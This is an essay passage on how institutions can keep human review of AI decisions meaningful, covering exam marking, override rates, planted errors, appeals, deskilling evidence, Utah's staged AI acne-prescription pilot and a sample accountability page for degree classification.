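Written reasons help only if they refer to something outside the AI's output. Li and colleagues give the example of checking a reference in a scientific paper. A real reference and an invented one look the same on the page, so checkers who read only the paper can't tell them apart, however many there are. Similarly, an examiner who reads only the AI's report can't tell whether the AI ignored the last page of the script.

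Her reason should therefore cite something specific in the student's work. "Good analysis but limited evaluation" could describe thousands of essays, and an AI could have written it. "She notices on page 3 that the two surveys used different age groups, but draws no conclusion from it" is much harder to write without reading the essay, and more useful to the student.

Writing a sentence or two of reasons for each case might take a couple of minutes, which adds up to ten hours for 300 scripts. An exam board might therefore ask for reasons only near grade boundaries and in a random sample of other scripts. The same rule should apply whether the examiner agrees with the AI or overrules it.

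The evidence that writing down reasons improves judgement is at most suggestive. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection, combined with explanations from the AI, reduced over-reliance on the AI and made decisions more accurate. But AI can now write specific, convincing reasons too, so a short conversation is a better test than a written reason. Once a term, a colleague could pick three scripts the examiner has marked and ask her why each got its mark.

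### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The easiest thing to measure is how often people change the AI's answer, but the override rate alone reveals very little. Suppose an examiner reviews 300 AI marks and changes six of them, an override rate of 2%. Any of these could have happened:

| | Wrong AI marks | Wrong marks she corrected | Right marks she spoiled | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
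| Good AI, careful examiner | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor AI, inattentive examiner | 30 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Good AI, confused examiner | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Setting a target for overrides would make things worse, because the careful examiner in the first row could meet a 5% target only by changing correct marks.

Researchers avoid the problem by counting four outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates following the AI when it is right, following it when it is wrong, overriding it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines good reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Researchers running an experiment already know which answers are right, but an institution has to find out, which it can do in several ways.

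One way to check that people catch an AI's mistakes is to plant errors. English exam boards already check markers' accuracy by slipping in scripts that senior examiners have marked. A board that used AI for marking could slip in wrong AI marks to see whether examiners correct them. The errors should resemble real ones, such as credit for a correct definition that doesn't answer the question, and the board must remove them before students get their results. Examiners should know that the board does this, but not where the errors are.

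If an examiner catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. That range is too wide to rank examiners, but the test would show whether she was checking at all. Planted errors may also keep people alert. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Airports add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags partly for this reason.

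Somebody can also mark a random sample of scripts without seeing the AI's marks. This takes 15 minutes a script, but it reveals kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Where AI screens applicants, the sample has to include rejected cases. As with the story prize, though, it will mostly reveal common faults and miss the rare brilliant applicant.

Time per case is easy to record, and it can show that an examiner didn't read an essay but not that she did. If she had a 3,000-word essay open for only 40 seconds, she didn't read it, but if she had it open for 15 minutes, she may have read it or done something else. If the institution published a minimum time, many examiners would keep essays open that long without reading them.

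### Appeals that start again

An appeal should go to a different person, who has the authority to make a new decision and not just to confirm that the first one followed the procedure. The person appealing shouldn't have to prove that the AI made a mistake, since they usually can't see how it worked.

Since 2016, reviewers of English school exams have been able to correct a marking error, but not to replace one reasonable mark with another. This makes sense when a qualified examiner has already judged the script, because otherwise students with the money to appeal could keep buying second opinions. It makes much less sense if the examiner only hurriedly approved an AI's mark. The appeal may then be the first time anyone has properly considered the work, so the reviewer should mark it from scratch without seeing the earlier mark.

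Appeals cost little because few people make them, but this also means they leave most decisions unchecked. Most of the American insurers' nursing-home refusals went unchallenged, and students whose marks are too high never appeal. An institution should therefore treat a successful appeal as a sign that other cases may be wrong too. Williamson asks whether one unexplained bad AI mark would require people to re-mark every response. An exam board should settle this before it uses the system, because the re-marking could cost more than the AI saved.

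### Keeping expertise alive

People who only review AI output may lose the ability to judge without it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after.

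The 19 doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months. But the study wasn't randomized, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods may explain some of the fall. It also can't show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

Some skills may fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Most could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, but many had trouble with the thinking, such as keeping track of their position or noticing that an instrument had failed. The study was small and looked at a different job, but if its findings apply to examiners, they might go on writing fluent comments for years while getting worse at deciding what mark an essay deserves.

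Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that this loss would matter even if AI did its tasks perfectly. Somebody would still have to explain why a result should count, challenge it and revise the practice behind it, and people learn to do this by taking part in the work. The loss can also go unnoticed while the output is good, until somebody has to explain or repair it. The paper argues for these claims but does not measure them.

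Nobody has established how many unaided cases are enough. A department might start by having examiners mark one script in ten without AI, plus a full set for each new examiner, and check whether agreement between its examiners gets worse. If it chooses these scripts at random, it can also use them to measure the AI's errors. Separate training courses are a riskier substitute. Williamson warns that schools might give professional development in assessment a lower priority than paid marking, or stop funding it after the initial enthusiasm.

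### Utah's acne pilot

An institution can also begin with full review and relax it as evidence grows. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The AI then grades the acne and chooses among eight topical treatments. Utah suspended its rule that only a licensed clinician may prescribe, but each prescription still carries a clinician's name.

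Oversight then loosens in three stages:

| Patients | What a physician does | Who can explain one prescription? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | The physician who approved it |
| Next 400 | Reviews each prescription within about a week of its issue | The reviewer, though the patient may already be using the cream |
| After that | Checks a sample | The reviewer if it was in the sample; otherwise nobody who has considered the patient |

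*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the final check as a weekly sample, but HealthDay and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a monthly sample of at least 10%. The office also says that two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage.

In the first stage, the physicians are fully accountable if they look at the patient's photographs and history. In the last stage, up to 90% of prescriptions carry the name of a physician who may never have seen the case. That physician can explain the rules the AI follows, but not why a particular patient got a particular cream. The physician is the system's owner, but the prescription makes it look as if they made the decision.

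Liability is clearer than accountability. According to the state office, patients keep their normal right to sue, and the company must either carry insurance that covers AI errors or insure itself. But the courts have not yet settled who pays. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether a company whose AI renews prescriptions bears the responsibility that a signing doctor normally would.

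This seems a reasonable trade for acne cream. The likely side effects are redness and dryness, the AI must refer severe cases and pregnant patients, and anyone can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend for a decision that was difficult to reverse.

The conditions for moving between stages are worth copying. The state office allows review to take place after a prescription goes out only if the AI and physicians have agreed in at least 95% of cases and the AI has never missed a rule requiring it to stop. If a patient is seriously injured, every case goes back to full human review.

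If physicians see the AI's choice before they approve it, some of the 95% agreement may be due to anchoring. The figure would be stronger evidence if they chose a treatment before seeing the AI's. Even if the AI missed no stopping rule in 500 cases, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or one in 170. If five of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were seriously wrong, a 10% sample would have only about a 41% chance of including any of them.

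It also matters who does the checking. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned late about an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. A university could likewise let its external examiners, who come from other universities, choose which cases to check.

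### A one-page record for degree classes

Suppose a British department has 200 final-year students. Software calculates each student's average and applies published rules, so an average of 70 earns a first-class degree and 60 an upper second. This step needs no AI and hardly any judgement. Under the same rules, somebody must look at the work of every student whose average is within one mark below a boundary, which is 20 people this year. A panel decides separately whether illness affected a student's results.

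The department could put the whole arrangement on one page:

| | |
|---|---|
| What the university claims | Qualified examiners judged that this graduate reached the standard for this class of degree |
| What AI may do | Look for missing or mistyped marks; list similar past cases after a reader has recorded a view |
| What AI may not do | Propose a class, summarise work in place of reading it, or assess illness claims |
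| Who decides | A named reader for each borderline student; the chair of the exam board, by name, for everyone else and for any case where the board overrules the reader |
| Who owns the system | The head of assessment, by name, who tests it each year and can switch it off |
| What the reader must see | All the student's marks, the dissertation, the markers' comments and the illness panel's finding |
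| What the reader must write | A class and a reason that refers to the student's work, before opening the AI's list; any later change, with the reason for it |
| Time allowed | 45 minutes for each borderline student, or 15 hours in total |
| How the university checks | Readers assess ten invented files a year, some with misleading AI lists; an external examiner questions readers about three real cases |
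| Appeals | An academic outside the board reads the work and recommends a class without seeing the first reader's reasons |
| Practice | Readers decide five of the 20 cases without any AI list |
| What reopens this page | A new model; three missed errors in the invented files; two successful appeals for the same reason; a change in what the university tells employers; otherwise, two years |

The page is written for modules that examiners marked themselves. If AI had produced the marks and nobody had read the scripts, careful treatment of 20 borderline students wouldn't make the claim in the first row true. Marking therefore needs its own page.

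For example, a student has an average of 69.4. Her reader sees that one poor second-year module pulled the average down, reads the dissertation and writes "a first, because the argument in chapter 3 is original and she tests it against the strongest objection". The AI then lists six past students with similar marks, four of whom got upper seconds. The reader may decide that consistency matters more and change the grade to an upper second, or find that none of the four had written a comparable dissertation and keep the first. In either case, the reader can explain the decision if the student or the board asks.

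The thresholds in the last row are somewhat arbitrary, but writing them down in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The department can also use a review to decide whether to give AI more work. If AI kept finding missing marks that staff had overlooked, the department could stop checking for them by hand. Even a perfect record on missing marks, though, would not justify letting AI choose the class.
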